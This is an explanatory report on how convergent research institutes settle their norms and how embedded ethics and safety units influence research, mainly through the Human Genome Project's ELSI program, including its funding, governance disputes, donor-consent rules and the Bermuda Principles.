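# How convergent research institutes formed their norms, and what AI safety institutes can learn

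## What are convergent research institutes, and how can an ethics or safety unit shape their research?

A convergent research institute is a center or program that combines disciplines that had worked separately, such as chemistry and toxicology or biology and computing. Since 1990, several large ones have also paid people to study the ethics, social effects or safety of their work. The Human Genome Project, the publicly funded effort to read the full sequence of human DNA, began the practice by setting aside a fixed share of its budget for research on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). Nanoscience centers and a synthetic biology center later made their own arrangements, and the AI safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023 face some of the same choices.

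The founders of such an institute have to decide matters that older departments settled long ago, such as who counts as an author and what counts as a result. Researchers have written a lot about whether people who study ethics or safety can affect those decisions, and through them the science, but there is little firm evidence.

### Convergence in research policy

The term "converging technologies" entered US research policy through a workshop that the National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce held in December 2001. The workshop's 2002 report grouped nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science under the label NBIC and gave them the shared purpose of improving human performance. Its contributors imagined direct links between brains and machines, as well as control over the genetics of people, animals and crops. They expected "widespread consensus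 about ethical, legal, and moral issues" to form in the process.

The European Commission convened 25 experts to work out a reply, and *Converging Technologies* (Nordmann, 2004) reports their conclusions. The group defined converging technologies as technologies and bodies of knowledge that "enable each other in the pursuit of a common goal". It had noticed that convergence programs all listed a set of fields and then a purpose. The American purpose was human performance, and a Norwegian researcher had proposed a version for waters that produce salmon. Since the definition includes a goal, someone has to choose it, and the group wanted social scientists and other interested parties to help. It also recommended *Begleitforschung*, or "accompanying research", in which social research runs alongside technical development. No institute had yet tried these proposals under that name.

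In 2011, scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used "convergence" more narrowly, to mean the merging of life sciences, physical sciences and engineering to advance health. The National Research Council's *Convergence* (2014), written by an expert committee at the US National Academies, uses the word in a similar sense. It describes convergence as an approach to problem-solving that cuts across disciplines and also builds partnerships to turn discoveries into products. Its examples of convergence institutes include Bio-X at Stanford, the Wyss Institute at Harvard and the Koch Institute for cancer research at MIT. The committee thought that economists, social scientists and humanists could contribute, but left open how large their role should be. Its essentials for a successful institute include committed leaders, inclusive governance and mutual respect across disciplines,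 but not an ethics unit.

### Why a new institute has to settle its norms

A norm is an informal rule that governs behavior in a group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which a norm depends on people expecting others to follow it and believing that others think it ought to be followed. Brushing one's teeth in the morning is a habit, not a norm, because people do it regardless of what they expect of others.

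Laboratories have many norms. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina, in *The Care of the Self and Blind Variation*, describes how molecular biologists advise one another to do experiments in person and warn that people who weren't present misread the results. A newcomer presumably learns this norm by watching colleagues follow it and sensing what they think of those who don't.

In an old department nearly everyone has had the same training, so rules like this one rarely need stating. A convergent institute brings together people whose rules differ, including those on authorship. The National Research Council committee cites figures showing that between 1990 and 2010 the average number of authors on a paper rose from 3.1 to 13.8 in astronomy, but only from 1.7 to 2.2 in mathematics. Physicists and mathematicians post drafts in open repositories before publication. Life scientists deposit gene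 sequences in shared databases, while consent and privacy limit what clinical researchers can share. Many scientists also believe that biology and medicine have done less than physics and engineering to agree on standards of measurement. A physicist, a cell biologist and a physician who start a joint project have to agree on each of these points, or they will discover halfway through that they are following different rules.

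Putting such people under one grant does not ensure that they agree on norms. The committee describes a US infertility research program whose funder required two distant universities to collaborate. The basic scientists and clinicians did not know each other and approached the questions differently. Individuals did their own research, some of it good, but the joint work failed. A large air quality study in Texas fared better with a much looser structure. Most of its members already knew one another, and they agreed on questions, methods and how to share resources. The two cases differ in too many ways to show that agreement on norms made the difference, but they suggest that a formal structure cannot replace such agreement.

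Norms are hard to change on purpose because nobody can repeal one as a legislature repeals a law. But new norms can form quickly, even among complete strangers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's review of studies of new social and political groups. If laboratories behave like those groups, an ethics or safety unit has its best chance to shape norms in an institute's first years. Even then, researchers have reason to follow the norms of their old disciplines. Many at convergence institutes win promotion and tenure through a home department, so a chemist who adopts the new institute's habits is still judged by chemists.

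### Epistemic cultures

*Epistemic Cultures* (Knorr Cetina, 1999) defines an epistemic culture as the arrangements that determine how people in a field know what they know. In practice, it is a research community's set of shared habits about what makes a good question or good evidence, and what work earns credit.

Knorr Cetina usually compares particle physics with molecular biology, and the contrast is plainest when something goes wrong. Physicists at a collider study the fault until they have data that explain it. When a reaction doesn't work, molecular biologists try several variants of the procedure and keep whichever one succeeds, often without learning why the first one failed. She calls this "blind variation", by analogy with mutation and natural selection.

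She treats neither habit as better science. A particle physicist can measure a detector's flaws and correct for them by calculation, but when a virus or plasmid that carries DNA into a cell produces the wrong protein, a biologist cannot subtract the error and has to remake the carrier until it works. Each habit depends on the equipment, materials and other habits around it, so molecular biologists could not work like physicists unless many of these changed together.

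This difference could cause problems for anyone who hopes to change a laboratory from inside. For example, documenting the cause of every failed experiment would take little extra effort for the physicists she observed, but the biologists would expect it to waste a month.

### Three ways to attach ethics to science

Ethicists and social scientists usually come from research cultures that are even more different. Many of them work alone, publish under a single name and rely on interviews or argument instead of measurement. The National Research Council committee expected more friction for that reason, but did not think it justified leaving them out.

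Karabin, Adsit-Morris and colleagues (2024), in *A conjunctural analysis of the origins of ‘embedded ELSI’*, distinguish three ways to involve ethicists and social scientists in scientific research. Under separate grants, scholars carry out their own studies alongside the science. They are free to choose their questions, but scientists can ignore the findings. Under the consultant model, scientists call in an expert when they want advice on ethics. This is cheap and quick, but a problem that no scientist notices may never reach the consultant. In an embedded unit, ethicists, social scientists or safety researchers work inside the organization or project they study. They can see decisions before they are final, but they depend on their hosts for access and often for money.

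Embedded ethicists need skill as well as permission. Gorman, Calleja-López and colleagues (2013) argue in *Integrating ethicists and social scientists into cutting edge research and technological development* that the newcomer needs what the sociologist Harry Collins calls interactional expertise, enough command of a field's language to discuss research strategy without being able to do the research. Collins spent years among gravitational wave physicists, which few embedded ethicists have time to do. In a blind test, a physicist put questions to Collins and to a real member of the field, and Collins was identified as the physicist slightly more often.

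The larger difficulty is that an embedded ethics unit may not control its own research questions. Karabin and colleagues trace the embedded model in US genomics to a $30 million study, run from 2000 to 2006, of screening for hereditary hemochromatosis, a disorder in which the body stores too much iron. The National Institutes of Health, which funded the study, had written the ethics component into its 1998 call for proposals. The call set the questions, the method (a quantitative survey), and the periods of the clinical study in which the ethics work could take place. The questions covered the acceptability of screening, discrimination and stigma, and the effects of the results on patients and families. The embedded researchers did not examine the views of people who might have refused screening, or whether the study should go ahead at all, which they were in no position to press.

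Embedding itself may not have been to blame. The funder could have written a less restrictive funding call and kept the ethicists in the same offices, and Karabin and colleagues want to open up the model rather than abandon it. But the case shows that ethicists embedded in a project can have less freedom than those funded by a separate grant.

### Ethics units and safety units

Safety researchers use mostly technical methods to study whether a material, organism or machine could do harm and how to prevent it. People in an ethics unit study who gains and who loses, what participants have agreed to, and whether the work should go ahead. An institute can do either job well and still neglect the other.

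The usual example is the 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, where biologists met to set principles for recombinant DNA research, which splices together DNA from different species. As a safety measure, they agreed to ban such work on highly pathogenic organisms. Science for the People, an activist group that included prominent scientists, objected in an open letter that the people developing a technique should not regulate it alone. Containment rules could not resolve this objection because it was about who should decide. Many of the biologists remembered Asilomar as a success of self-government, while some later scholars have argued that the participants defined the risks in technical terms and left aside the social and political ones.

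Safety units can probably influence research more easily than ethics units can. A toxicologist brings a chemist measurements, which the chemist already accepts as evidence. Safety staff are therefore likely to change experiments more often than ethicists do, but to question the purpose of the work less often. AI safety institutes, which test advanced AI models, mostly resemble safety units.

### A scale of influence

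People who credit a unit with "influence" can mean anything from a canceled experiment to a lively seminar. Six levels keep these apart, according to what the unit changes:

1. Whether scientists do the work. They start, delay or abandon a project because of the unit.
2. Which questions they ask. Michael Gorman, a psychologist, and a materials scientist jointly advised a student who began from a chart of global problems and ended up testing nanomaterials that might help in the study of blood flow.
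3. How they design their studies. Erik Fisher, a humanist in an engineering laboratory, asked a researcher about the reasons for certain decisions. The researcher then tried a different compound in a synthesis, and it gave a higher yield with less fouling of the instruments.
4. Rules of conduct, for instance on consent, data sharing or laboratory safety.
5. Law and policy outside the institute. The hemochromatosis study fed into medical guidelines that advised against screening the general population.
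6. Discussion only. People talk about the issues, and the research goes on as it would have anyway.

Levels 1 to 3 count as shaping research direction, meaning which questions scientists study, with what methods and on what terms. The other levels mostly concern conduct around the research or the later use of its results. The boundaries are not always clear. A consent form seldom stops an experiment, but the Asilomar ban prohibited some experiments and so reached level 1.

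A high place on the scale does not mean greater moral worth. A law that protects patients from losing their insurance may do far more good than a better compound. Fisher's case is also awkward because the change made the chemistry cleaner and more productive, so a good chemist with no interest in ethics might have welcomed it just as much.

How much a unit can influence research depends partly on when it joins. Gorman and colleagues call work at the start of a line of research "upstream", work on projects already under way "midstream", and work in the late stages "downstream". Gorman's joint project was upstream and Fisher's was midstream. Someone who joins downstream is the least likely to change the research itself, but may still affect its publication, applications and regulation.

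### Why influence is hard to prove

Placing a unit on the scale requires knowing what would have happened without it. There was only one Human Genome Project, and it had an ethics program, so we can't compare it with a version that had none. The same problem arises in a single laboratory, where the researcher who changed the compound after talking to Fisher might have made the same change a month later without that conversation.

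Other forces act on scientists at the same time. The guidelines against hemochromatosis screening reflected concerns about cost, insurance and psychological effects, which the ethics researchers had studied or could have raised. But the medical evidence on benefits and risks was also inconclusive, and that alone might have been enough to produce the guidelines. In the larger programs, other possible causes include activists, legislators, journalists and the funder's worries about its reputation.

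The people giving these accounts have a stake in them. Fisher published the account of the compound with the engineer who had invited him into the laboratory. Gorman reports that his partner once rushed into his office to explain how attention to social goals had made the science better. That may well be true, but Gorman is describing his own success. The critics also have a stake. Karabin and colleagues rely partly on interviews with people who took part in the events, and they write as advocates of a broader role for ethics research.

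Asking scientists whether ethics matters to them would tell us little about how they act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long series of studies in which people's conduct did not match their stated beliefs. There is also no agreed measure to use instead. When the genome project's ethics program began, its founders had not settled how to measure its results.

Dated documents provide some of the best evidence that an ethics or safety unit influenced research. These include calls for proposals, budgets, and study plans from before and after the unit gave its advice, which can be compared. Testimony carries more weight when it goes against the speaker's interest, as when a scientist who resented the ethicists admits that they changed the experiment, or an ethicist reports having changed nothing. Even a dated revision shows only that the unit contributed to the change, and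 the scientists may have been about to make it anyway.

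## How was the Human Genome Project's ethics program founded, funded and governed?

The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy (DOE) shared the work, and both agencies paid for research on the project's ethical, legal and social implications. NIH ran its part through a new National Center for Human Genome Research, which became the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) in 1997.

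In *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*, Dolan, Lee and Cho (2022) call the idea behind the ethics program "the ELSI hypothesis". The idea was that the best way to produce informed science policy for the project was to reserve part of its budget for that purpose. All three work in the field that the program created, and NHGRI funds the center where Dolan works.

### The disputes behind the program

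Anyone who proposed to map human genes in the 1980s had to reckon with eugenics, which had supplied the rationale for forced sterilization in the United States and inspired the Holocaust. *Self-Critical Federal Science?* (Juengst 1996) describes a more recent failure. In the 1970s, mass screening for carriers of genetic diseases attracted such bad press that Congress's network of regional genetic services gradually lost its funding. Eric Juengst headed NIH's ELSI branch from 1990 to 1994, so he has first-hand knowledge of the program but is also an interested party.

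Molecular biologists also remembered the recombinant DNA dispute. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, took part in the Asilomar conference and left worried that irrational public fears would lead to regulation. By 1979 he was writing that the dangers had been overblown, and he blamed the episode on "misguided egalitarianism", as Karabin and colleagues report. The dispute left NIH with a committee that reviewed the safety of such experiments, but Hanna (1995) points out in *Society's Choices* that the committee was not designed to monitor how people used genetic information. A congressional ethics committee created in 1985 might have taken up the subject, but it did not last.

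Both main feasibility studies for the genome project had sections on ethical and social questions, such as discrimination based on test results. At a congressional hearing in 1988, with Watson present, the bioethicist Thomas Murray asked Congress, federal agencies and private foundations to support scholarship on these questions. According to Juengst, though, nobody had suggested that the project itself pay for it.

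### Watson's announcement and the set-aside

NIH chose Watson to lead its genome effort in the autumn of 1988. Juengst dates the founding of the ethics program to a press conference on October 1, when Watson answered a reporter's question by promising the program 3 to 5 percent of the budget. Karabin and colleagues put the promise at up to 3 percent. They also describe a press conference some days earlier at which Watson promised "considerable emphasis" on ethics and recalled the misuse of genetics in Germany, so he had evidently thought about the subject even if he improvised the figure. The funding promise surprised both the scientists and the congressional subcommittee that funded NIH.

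NIH set up a working group on ethics in January 1989 and asked for the first grant applications in March. Nancy Wexler, a clinical psychologist and president of the Hereditary Disease Foundation, chaired the group. Its six other members included Jonathan Beckwith, a molecular biologist who was skeptical of the genome project. By 1990 the call for proposals listed nine topics, among them insurance and employment, reproductive decisions, past misuses of genetics and the commercial use of genetic data.

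DOE, which had come to genetics through its research on radiation, had made no similar commitment. At a 1989 hearing, Senator Al Gore told a DOE official that setting money aside would be "a signal of whether you are really taken seriously", and asked for a sum comparable to NIH's. While the department hesitated, Watson warned that Congress would "chop your head off" if DOE refused. DOE agreed to 3 percent and kept its share at that level. NIH also began at 3 percent but reached 5 percent in 1991.

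In June 1993, Congress made NIH's practice compulsory through the NIH Revitalization Act, which required the agency to spend at least 5 percent of the genome center's budget on "reviewing and funding proposals" about the project's ethical and legal issues. NHGRI applies the percentage to its extramural budget, the money it gives to outside researchers. The wording protected grants, but the working group gained nothing from the law because it drew on the two agencies' administrative budgets.

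### Watson's motives

Watson's colleagues wondered why he wanted the ethics program. At a 1990 briefing, a senior NIH official asked why he would spend so much money on "self-styled 'ethicists'". Watson answered that the public was already concerned, so the cat was out of the bag. The official replied, "Why put the cat on TV?"

People who had worked closely with Watson told Hanna that he sincerely believed in the program. Some of what he did supports this, since it went beyond what he needed to do to appear concerned. He wanted Beckwith in the working group, urged the group to seek money for trials of carrier testing for cystic fibrosis, and suggested that the ethics share might rise to 10 percent by 1996.

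Other observers saw the program as protection against critics, or as an "unavoidable political tax" that Watson accepted so he could get on with the science. The project depended on Congress for funding every year, and several members worried about discrimination or abortion. According to Lori Andrews, a law professor who later chaired the working group, Watson said at a policy meeting that he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done", with the former child star Shirley Temple Black at its head. Watson may have been joking, and Andrews published the story after resigning in protest, so it is weak evidence of what he intended in 1988.

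All of these motives could have been present at once. Watson and Juengst later wrote that scientists should plan for the social effects of their work because science and society constantly affect each other. Juengst notes that this can be read as conscience or as enlightened self-interest, since laws against genetic discrimination protect patients and make genetic research easier. On both readings, Watson assumed that the genome project was worth doing. The program could help geneticists work responsibly, but it was not going to fund a study of whether the public's money would do more good elsewhere.

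### How much money the program received

NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024) gives the set-aside for fiscal 1990 as $1,571,036, which would be the planned 3 percent of a budget of about $52 million. Karabin and colleagues give the genome project's funding "in the first year" as $27.9 million, but that figure most likely belongs to fiscal 1988. Hanna notes that genome research first had its own line in the federal budget that year, two years before the ethics grants began. Dividing the set-aside by $27.9 million gives 5.6 percent, but the two figures probably come from different years, and there is no good reason to think that NIH exceeded 3 percent in 1990.

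By 1993, the NIH ethics program had paid out a little over $10 million, about as much as one genome researcher, Eric Lander, received in that year alone. By the end of fiscal 1999, the totals were over $58 million at NIH and $18.2 million at DOE, which eventually closed its program. NHGRI's annual set-aside grew to about $22 million in 2020 and $23.5 million in 2023.

Between 2018 and 2021, the share stayed between 5.1 and 5.4 percent, so in practice the legal minimum has also been close to a maximum. In 2023, about 60 percent of the set-aside went to research projects that investigators proposed themselves. Training took 11 percent, and research centers and other activities that NHGRI initiated took 22 percent. Only $0.7 million, or 3 percent, went to ethics research embedded in genomics projects.

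### How academic grants shaped the research

NIH distributed the ethics money much as it distributes money for biology. Researchers proposed projects, panels of specialists scored them, and an advisory council reviewed the results. Juengst argues that this system protects independence as well as public funding allows, because officials do not dictate a grantee's conclusions. NIH once canceled a conference grant that reviewers had approved, but it reinstated the grant, and the affair became a national controversy. Scholars could also study the project itself, and one geneticist remarked after a review meeting that the program "feeds the dogs that bite it". The sociologist Stephen Hilgartner first studied the project's effects on small laboratories, then how its leaders set priorities.

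Under the same system, only people who could write a federal grant application had a say in the agenda. Hanna points out that the first grants, worth nearly $900,000, went to eight white men in academic and science policy posts, for projects with similar titles. NIH assembled a different set of reviewers for each application, so no panel saw the whole portfolio. Most of the results appeared in scholarly books and journals that few policymakers read.

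The grant system also suited some disciplines better than others. NIH's standard large grant, the R01, requires preliminary data, which a psychologist who surveys patients can supply more easily than a philosopher can. In 2000, advisers who had reviewed the portfolio found very few legal, philosophical, theological, sociological or economic analyses, and thought the R01 might be the reason. Dolan and colleagues suspect that work with no prospect of clinical use may also have had low priority, but say that checking this would require a new review of the portfolio.

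Much of the program's early work concerned how genetic knowledge would be used outside the laboratory. In 1990, advisers chose four priorities: the introduction of genetic tests into medicine, privacy, discrimination and education. When a workshop ranked policy questions in 1991, it gave no rating to the question of whether the project should go ahead. Two early grantees, George Annas and Sherman Elias, thought this was reasonable because the project was the wrong body to fund a study of its own worth. They asked Lander whether the project would distort research in molecular biology, and he answered that it was much more likely to distort bioethics.

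Hanna found only one early grant that dealt directly with the project's effects on science itself, a $100,000 study of links between universities and industry. Hilgartner's work suggests that this may be an undercount, but the working group did neglect the subject. Some members assumed that other staff at the genome center were dealing with patents and conflicts of interest. Watson then clashed with NIH's director, Bernadine Healy, over both issues, which contributed to his resignation.

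### Why the working group could not make policy

In its first five-year plan, the genome project had promised policy options as well as research. When Representative David Obey pressed Watson for practical results in 1990, Watson urged the working group to help produce them. NIH soon published aims such as setting rules for the confidentiality of test results and minimum qualifications for clinicians. Hanna calls these "awesome goals for an entire government", let alone for a group of seven.

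The group had almost no standing to pursue them. Federal rules treated working groups as temporary, and under the law on advisory committees this one did not exist between its meetings. Most of its members were consultants whom the genome center's director could dismiss at any time. At a 1991 hearing, a congressman asked Healy how a recommendation for new legislation would get to Congress. Healy said that anyone could read the program's reports, but that the government's own response would have to pass through the health department and then the White House. Wexler also used a quicker, informal route, briefing Hillary Clinton on the group's insurance proposals at an awards dinner.

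In April 1992, the House Committee on Government Operations concluded that the ethics programs were well suited to supporting research but had no process for making policy recommendations. The committee wanted a separate advisory commission. NIH could instead have given the working group a permanent charter, but Hanna warned that an ethics commission under the genome project would look like the "fox guarding the chicken coop".

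Juengst thought the critics were asking for the wrong thing. He believed the grantees were already doing the policy work, each in a field they knew, and together formed an "un-commission" that needed a meeting place more than a central authority. Francis Collins, the geneticist who succeeded Watson in 1993, preferred a stronger central group. He gave it two professional staff positions, paid for from the budget for his own new laboratories, and added clinicians, lay members and genome scientists. Juengst called the change a mistake. He also reported that historical and philosophical projects now needed a longer defense from staff before NIH would fund them, even after reviewers had approved them.

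### The conflict of 1996

By the mid-1990s, some genome scientists thought the working group had lost touch with their research. If it wanted to reform health care, one grumbled, "let Hillary pay for it". Andrews replaced Wexler as chair in 1995.

Early in 1996, Collins vetoed a plan for an anthology on behavioral genetics. Andrews resigned in February, complaining that the genome center had interfered with the group's budget and position statements. She also said Collins had "begun to stack" the group by adding a genome scientist as a voting member without a nomination or a vote. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing its opinions, but said its autonomy had to have some limits because it was "not a free-standing commission". He was legally right, and Congress had been told so for years.

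The sociologist Troy Duster temporarily replaced Andrews and urged that the group become independent of the genome center. Duster was alarmed that doctors could diagnose far more genetic conditions than they could treat. He called it "particularly absurd" to spend 95 percent on mapping and sequencing and 5 percent on the social consequences, and asked, "What about 50:50?" An even split would have paid for much more research on those consequences, but it would not have made the working group more independent, because the grants went to outside scholars and the group would still have answered to the genome center.

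On April 30, Collins and Ari Patrinos, his counterpart at DOE, appointed an outside committee of 11 to review the arrangement. A law professor and a geneticist co-chaired it, and its members included Hilgartner and the genome scientist Maynard Olson. Collins and Patrinos mainly asked the committee which functions the program would need in future and who should perform them, so it had little reason to investigate the quarrel.

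The committee published its conclusions that December in the *Report of the Joint NIH/DOE Committee*. It found that the working group's mission was so broad that it confused people, and that the group had given less detailed advice on grants than it might have. The committee noted "serious concerns" about the group's lack of resources and independence. It also noted complaints that the genome center's staff had withheld essential information, but did not decide whether the complaints were justified.

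The committee objected mainly to the group's position in government. It argued that agencies whose mission was to map and sequence genes were badly placed to write policy on insurance and employment. It cited the example of the Task Force on Genetic Testing, which at NIH was technically a subcommittee of a subcommittee of one center's advisory council.

It recommended dividing up the work. A smaller committee would oversee the ethics grants at both agencies, and NIH would coordinate research ethics across its institutes. A new advisory committee in the office of the health secretary would take over policy. The grants program would stay inside the genome project, where it could keep a "realistic connection" to the science. The remaining members of the working group resigned, expecting the new structure, and by 1997 the group no longer existed.

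### What replaced the working group

Andrews saw these events as an attempt to curtail the group's independence, and there is a case for that view. The working group could choose its own subjects and launch task forces on them, and its agenda had drifted away from NIH's. Since 1997, its three successors at the genome institute have had a narrower job, mostly analyzing the grants and suggesting priorities. In 2003, the advisers described NHGRI as an agency with "no mandate to oversee the development of policies". They suggested that ethics researchers should produce knowledge and leave its translation to the institute's policy office.

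The other reading is that policy work moved to bodies better placed to do it. Collins himself created a bioethics committee for all of NIH in July 1997. The health secretary chartered an advisory committee on genetic testing in June 1998, and its successor, which lasted until 2011, dealt with largely the same issues as the working group had. Dolan and colleagues leave readers to judge whether Collins meant to curtail the working group, but add that few of the bodies that took over its policy work were truly independent of NIH's priorities.

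Both readings have some support. In 1993 Collins spent money from his own laboratories' budget to strengthen the group, which suggests he did not want to be rid of it then. Members of Congress had been asking for a better-placed policy body since 1992, well before the quarrel. However, Collins helped to choose the reviewers less than three months after Andrews resigned in protest against him. The move also gave ethics advisers more reach over medical practice but put them further from the laboratories. Those who stayed close to genome research could no longer set their own agenda, so they became less independent on that subject.

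Dolan and colleagues conclude that agencies outside NIH should make national science policy, and that funders should decide who is responsible for turning ethics research into policy. The ELSI hypothesis was therefore about half right. The set-aside has funded a research field for more than three decades, and its grantees have had some influence on law and research practice, but it gave no one the authority to act on their findings.

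### The program in 2025 and 2026

The president's budget request for fiscal 2026 proposed merging the genome institute into the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, according to NHGRI. The merger could have cast doubt on the ethics program, because its guaranteed money is a percentage of the genome institute's grants. Congress kept the institute separate and gave it $663.2 million, according to the *Director's Update* that acting director Carolyn Hutter presented to its advisory council in May 2026 (Hutter, 2026). The fiscal 2027 request restores the institute's separate budget line but would cut its funding by about 6.5 percent, to $620 million.

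At the same council meeting, the institute presented a plan to renew its main ethics grant calls, which were due to expire on November 19, 2026. *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research (Clinical Trial Optional)* (NHGRI, 2026) proposed only minor changes and described four research areas: the design of genomic research, the use of genomics in health care, people's norms and beliefs about genomics, and the role of organizations. In June, NHGRI (2026) posted a forecast of the next call and listed it under fiscal 2028.

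Some of the wording differs, however. In March 2025, the program's web page, NHGRI's *Ethical, Legal and Social Implications Research Program*, expressed particular interest in communities that medicine had underserved or mistreated. The 2026 plan encourages applicants to involve communities "where appropriate" but does not single out those communities. The plan is short, so the omission may mean little. It also asks for "rigorous and replicable approaches that yield objective findings". Legal and normative analyses remain eligible, although it is unclear what would count as a replicable finding in philosophy.

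How NIH now manages its grants may matter more. Hutter (2026), in *Inside Extramural*, wrote in August that the institute had fewer staff to manage grants and was more often paying for several years of a project up front, which can leave less money for new projects in any one year. The institute was also issuing fewer calls for proposals on specific topics, but Hutter still named the impact of genomics on society as part of its scientific focus.

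Other commitments run longer. In September 2024, the institute renewed its national resource center for ethics research with $9.4 million over five years, according to Columbia University's *Columbia Division of Ethics to Co-lead $9.4M Genomic Ethics Initiative* (2024). The institute also supports a consortium exploring machine-learning tools to predict the effects of disease-causing genetic variants. The consortium's stated purpose includes studying the ethical, legal and social implications of such tools.

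## Did the ethics program change genome research?

The ethics program could pay scholars to study genome research, but it could not tell genome scientists what to do. It changed the science only where scientists or their funders took up its ideas. The best places to look for such changes are a few episodes from the 1990s and 2000s, most of which Boyer and McEwen describe in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)*. Both became directors of the program in the 1990s, so they are judging their own work. Some of their claims can be checked against archived emails, published guidelines and other people's recollections.

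### The donors of the reference sequence

To sequence a human genome, laboratories first broke a donor's DNA into fragments and copied them inside bacteria. This produced a "clone library", which they could duplicate and send to sequencing centers around the world. According to Boyer and McEwen, it became clear in 1995 that most of the first sequence would come from one person's library. The scientists at first saw no serious problem, since the sample carried no name. Some ethics researchers replied that the donor might one day be identified, which could expose the donor and their relatives to discrimination. They also thought one person's DNA was poorly suited to a sequence meant to represent all of humanity.

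Undark's *Haunting the Human Genome Project* (2024) draws on more than 100 archived documents. It reports that in the spring of 1996, project members learned that laboratories had made several DNA libraries without informed consent or ethical review. One apparently came from the corpse of a 19-year-old who had died by suicide. Relatives had given the body to science but had never agreed to this use. Other libraries contained the DNA of Pieter de Jong, one of the scientists who built them.

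In August 1996, Collins and Patrinos approved new rules in the U.S. Department of Energy's *NCHGR-DOE Guidance on Human Subjects Issues in Large-Scale DNA Sequencing*. The rules required an institutional review board, a committee that checks research on human subjects, to approve each new library before work began. They advised laboratories not to recruit their own staff as donors. Scientists were not to know who the donors were, and donors were not to be able to confirm that the project had used their DNA. The first complete sequence would be a mosaic of several people's DNA, with only small amounts from the old libraries.

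Boyer and McEwen call this the first time that the program's expertise in bioethics contributed directly to the daily work of genome scientists. A timeline from the U.S. Department of Energy (2022) gives them some support, because it lists the ethics working group's own guidelines on consent for large-scale sequencing next to the agencies' rules. But the project's leaders had other reasons to want a mosaic. They worried that a donor might go to the press or claim to own the sequence. In June 1996, they received an email, apparently from Melvin Simon, who ran a cloning laboratory at the California Institute of Technology, warning that only a mosaic or anonymous donors would make such claims very difficult.

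On paper, the new rules reached level 3 on the scale of influence, because they changed the design of the sequence. De Jong then recruited 20 volunteers through a Buffalo newspaper in the spring of 1997. A genetic counselor obtained their consent and took their blood, and de Jong chose one man and one woman at random without knowing who they were. The consent form said "we expect that no more than 10% of the eventual DNA sequence" would come from the donor's DNA. The man's library, RP11, was ready first and was of good quality. By September 1998, project leaders were planning to take 60 to 90 percent of the sequence from a single library, and they wanted to use RP11.

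Collins wrote to colleagues that month that the word "expect" did not strictly forbid the plan, "but how far can we push this?" In October he joined a conference call with the chair of the hospital's review board. According to another participant's notes, he said that the 10 percent limit would devastate the project's momentum. Days later, the board voted unanimously against trying to find the ten male volunteers and ask them again. Its members reasoned that an expectation was not a guarantee, that contact could endanger the donor's anonymity, and that a delay would itself be unethical because so many patients stood to benefit.

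RP11 supplied just over 74 percent of the draft genome published in 2001. Six of the eight libraries named in the paper were old libraries that had caused concern in 1996. Four of those six came from de Jong and together supplied more than 9 percent of the draft.

The people involved disagree about why this happened. Collins told Undark that it was hard to stitch different people's DNA together accurately, although the rules he had signed in 1996 gave "no scientific reason" for taking the whole sequence from one person. Robert Waterston, who headed one of the main sequencing centers, thought this difficulty was a minor consideration. He, de Jong and Patrinos blamed the race with Celera, a company that had promised in 1998 to finish a human genome by 2001. "We were panicking," Patrinos said, adding that this was no excuse. His account deserves some weight because he was admitting a fault of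 his own. Collins denied both that Celera was the driving factor and that he had pressured the review board.

The confidentiality rule also made the 10 percent promise harder to keep. The 1996 rules prohibited contacting donors again, to protect them, so nobody could easily ask RP11 for permission. By then the ethics working group no longer existed. At least one genome scientist, Maynard Olson, protested. He wrote to Collins that he was "deeply distressed" to hear a genome center's director argue that the consent form did not mean what it said.

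The rules of conduct, which belong at level 4, lasted. They required review before work starts, trained people to take consent, and a blind choice of donor. The design change was dropped once it caused delays. Boyer and McEwen write that the wisdom of the 1996 rules became especially apparent when a commercial sequence drew criticism for relying on one well-known scientist. They don't mention in this account that most of the public sequence also came from one man. Several experts told Undark that the man probably suffered no concrete harm, but Paul Appelbaum, who studies ethics in medicine and genetics at Columbia University, thought that breaking promises in signed consent forms could damage trust in research generally.

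### The Bermuda Principles

Six months before the donor rules, the project had adopted another norm, and this one held. At a meeting in Bermuda in February 1996, its leaders agreed that laboratories should add new human DNA sequences to public databases daily. Biologists usually shared data when they published a paper, and the project's own 1992 policy had allowed six months to release data.

*The Bermuda Triangle* (Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the idea of daily release to biologists who studied a tiny worm, *C. elegans*. Since the 1970s and 1980s, they had shared maps of the worm's cells and genes long before publication, to catch errors and avoid duplicating one another's work. Two of them, John Sulston and Waterston, brought the practice with them when they went on to sequence human DNA. Daily release also addressed a fear that gene patents would hold up research.

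The idea still needed powerful supporters, because some leading scientists worried about releasing poor data and losing the chance to publish first. NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, which together funded 90 percent of the human sequencing, backed the rule. Germany, Japan and France had policies that conflicted with it and had to make exceptions to stay in the project. Between 1998 and 2003, the leaders also revised the principles to protect scientists who had produced data but not yet published their analysis.

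Jones and colleagues credit biologists and funders with this norm, not the ethics program. Some of the program's grantees studied gene patents, so they shared one of the concerns behind the norm, but that is different from proposing daily release. The program's clearest connection to the norm came later, when it helped pay for research on the norm's history. According to the archive record of Waterston's emails to the historians (2017), that research had support from the Duke Center for Public Genomics, which the genome institute funded.

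The two norms of 1996 are worth comparing because Collins backed both and the same race put pressure on both. Daily release helped the laboratories work faster and kept the sequence out of private hands. Using a mosaic of donors slowed them down and mainly benefited donors who did not know whether the project was using their DNA. Daily release lasted and the mosaic gave way, perhaps more because of these effects than because of any difference in how scientists felt about ethics.

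### Consent for stored tissue

Hospitals and laboratories keep large collections of tissue from past patients and research subjects. In the early 1990s, researchers assumed they could study these samples without consent as long as no names were attached. Scholars funded by the ethics program began to question this, and in 1994 the program and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) brought them together with geneticists and pathologists. Boyer and McEwen describe the discussions as "sometimes explosive".

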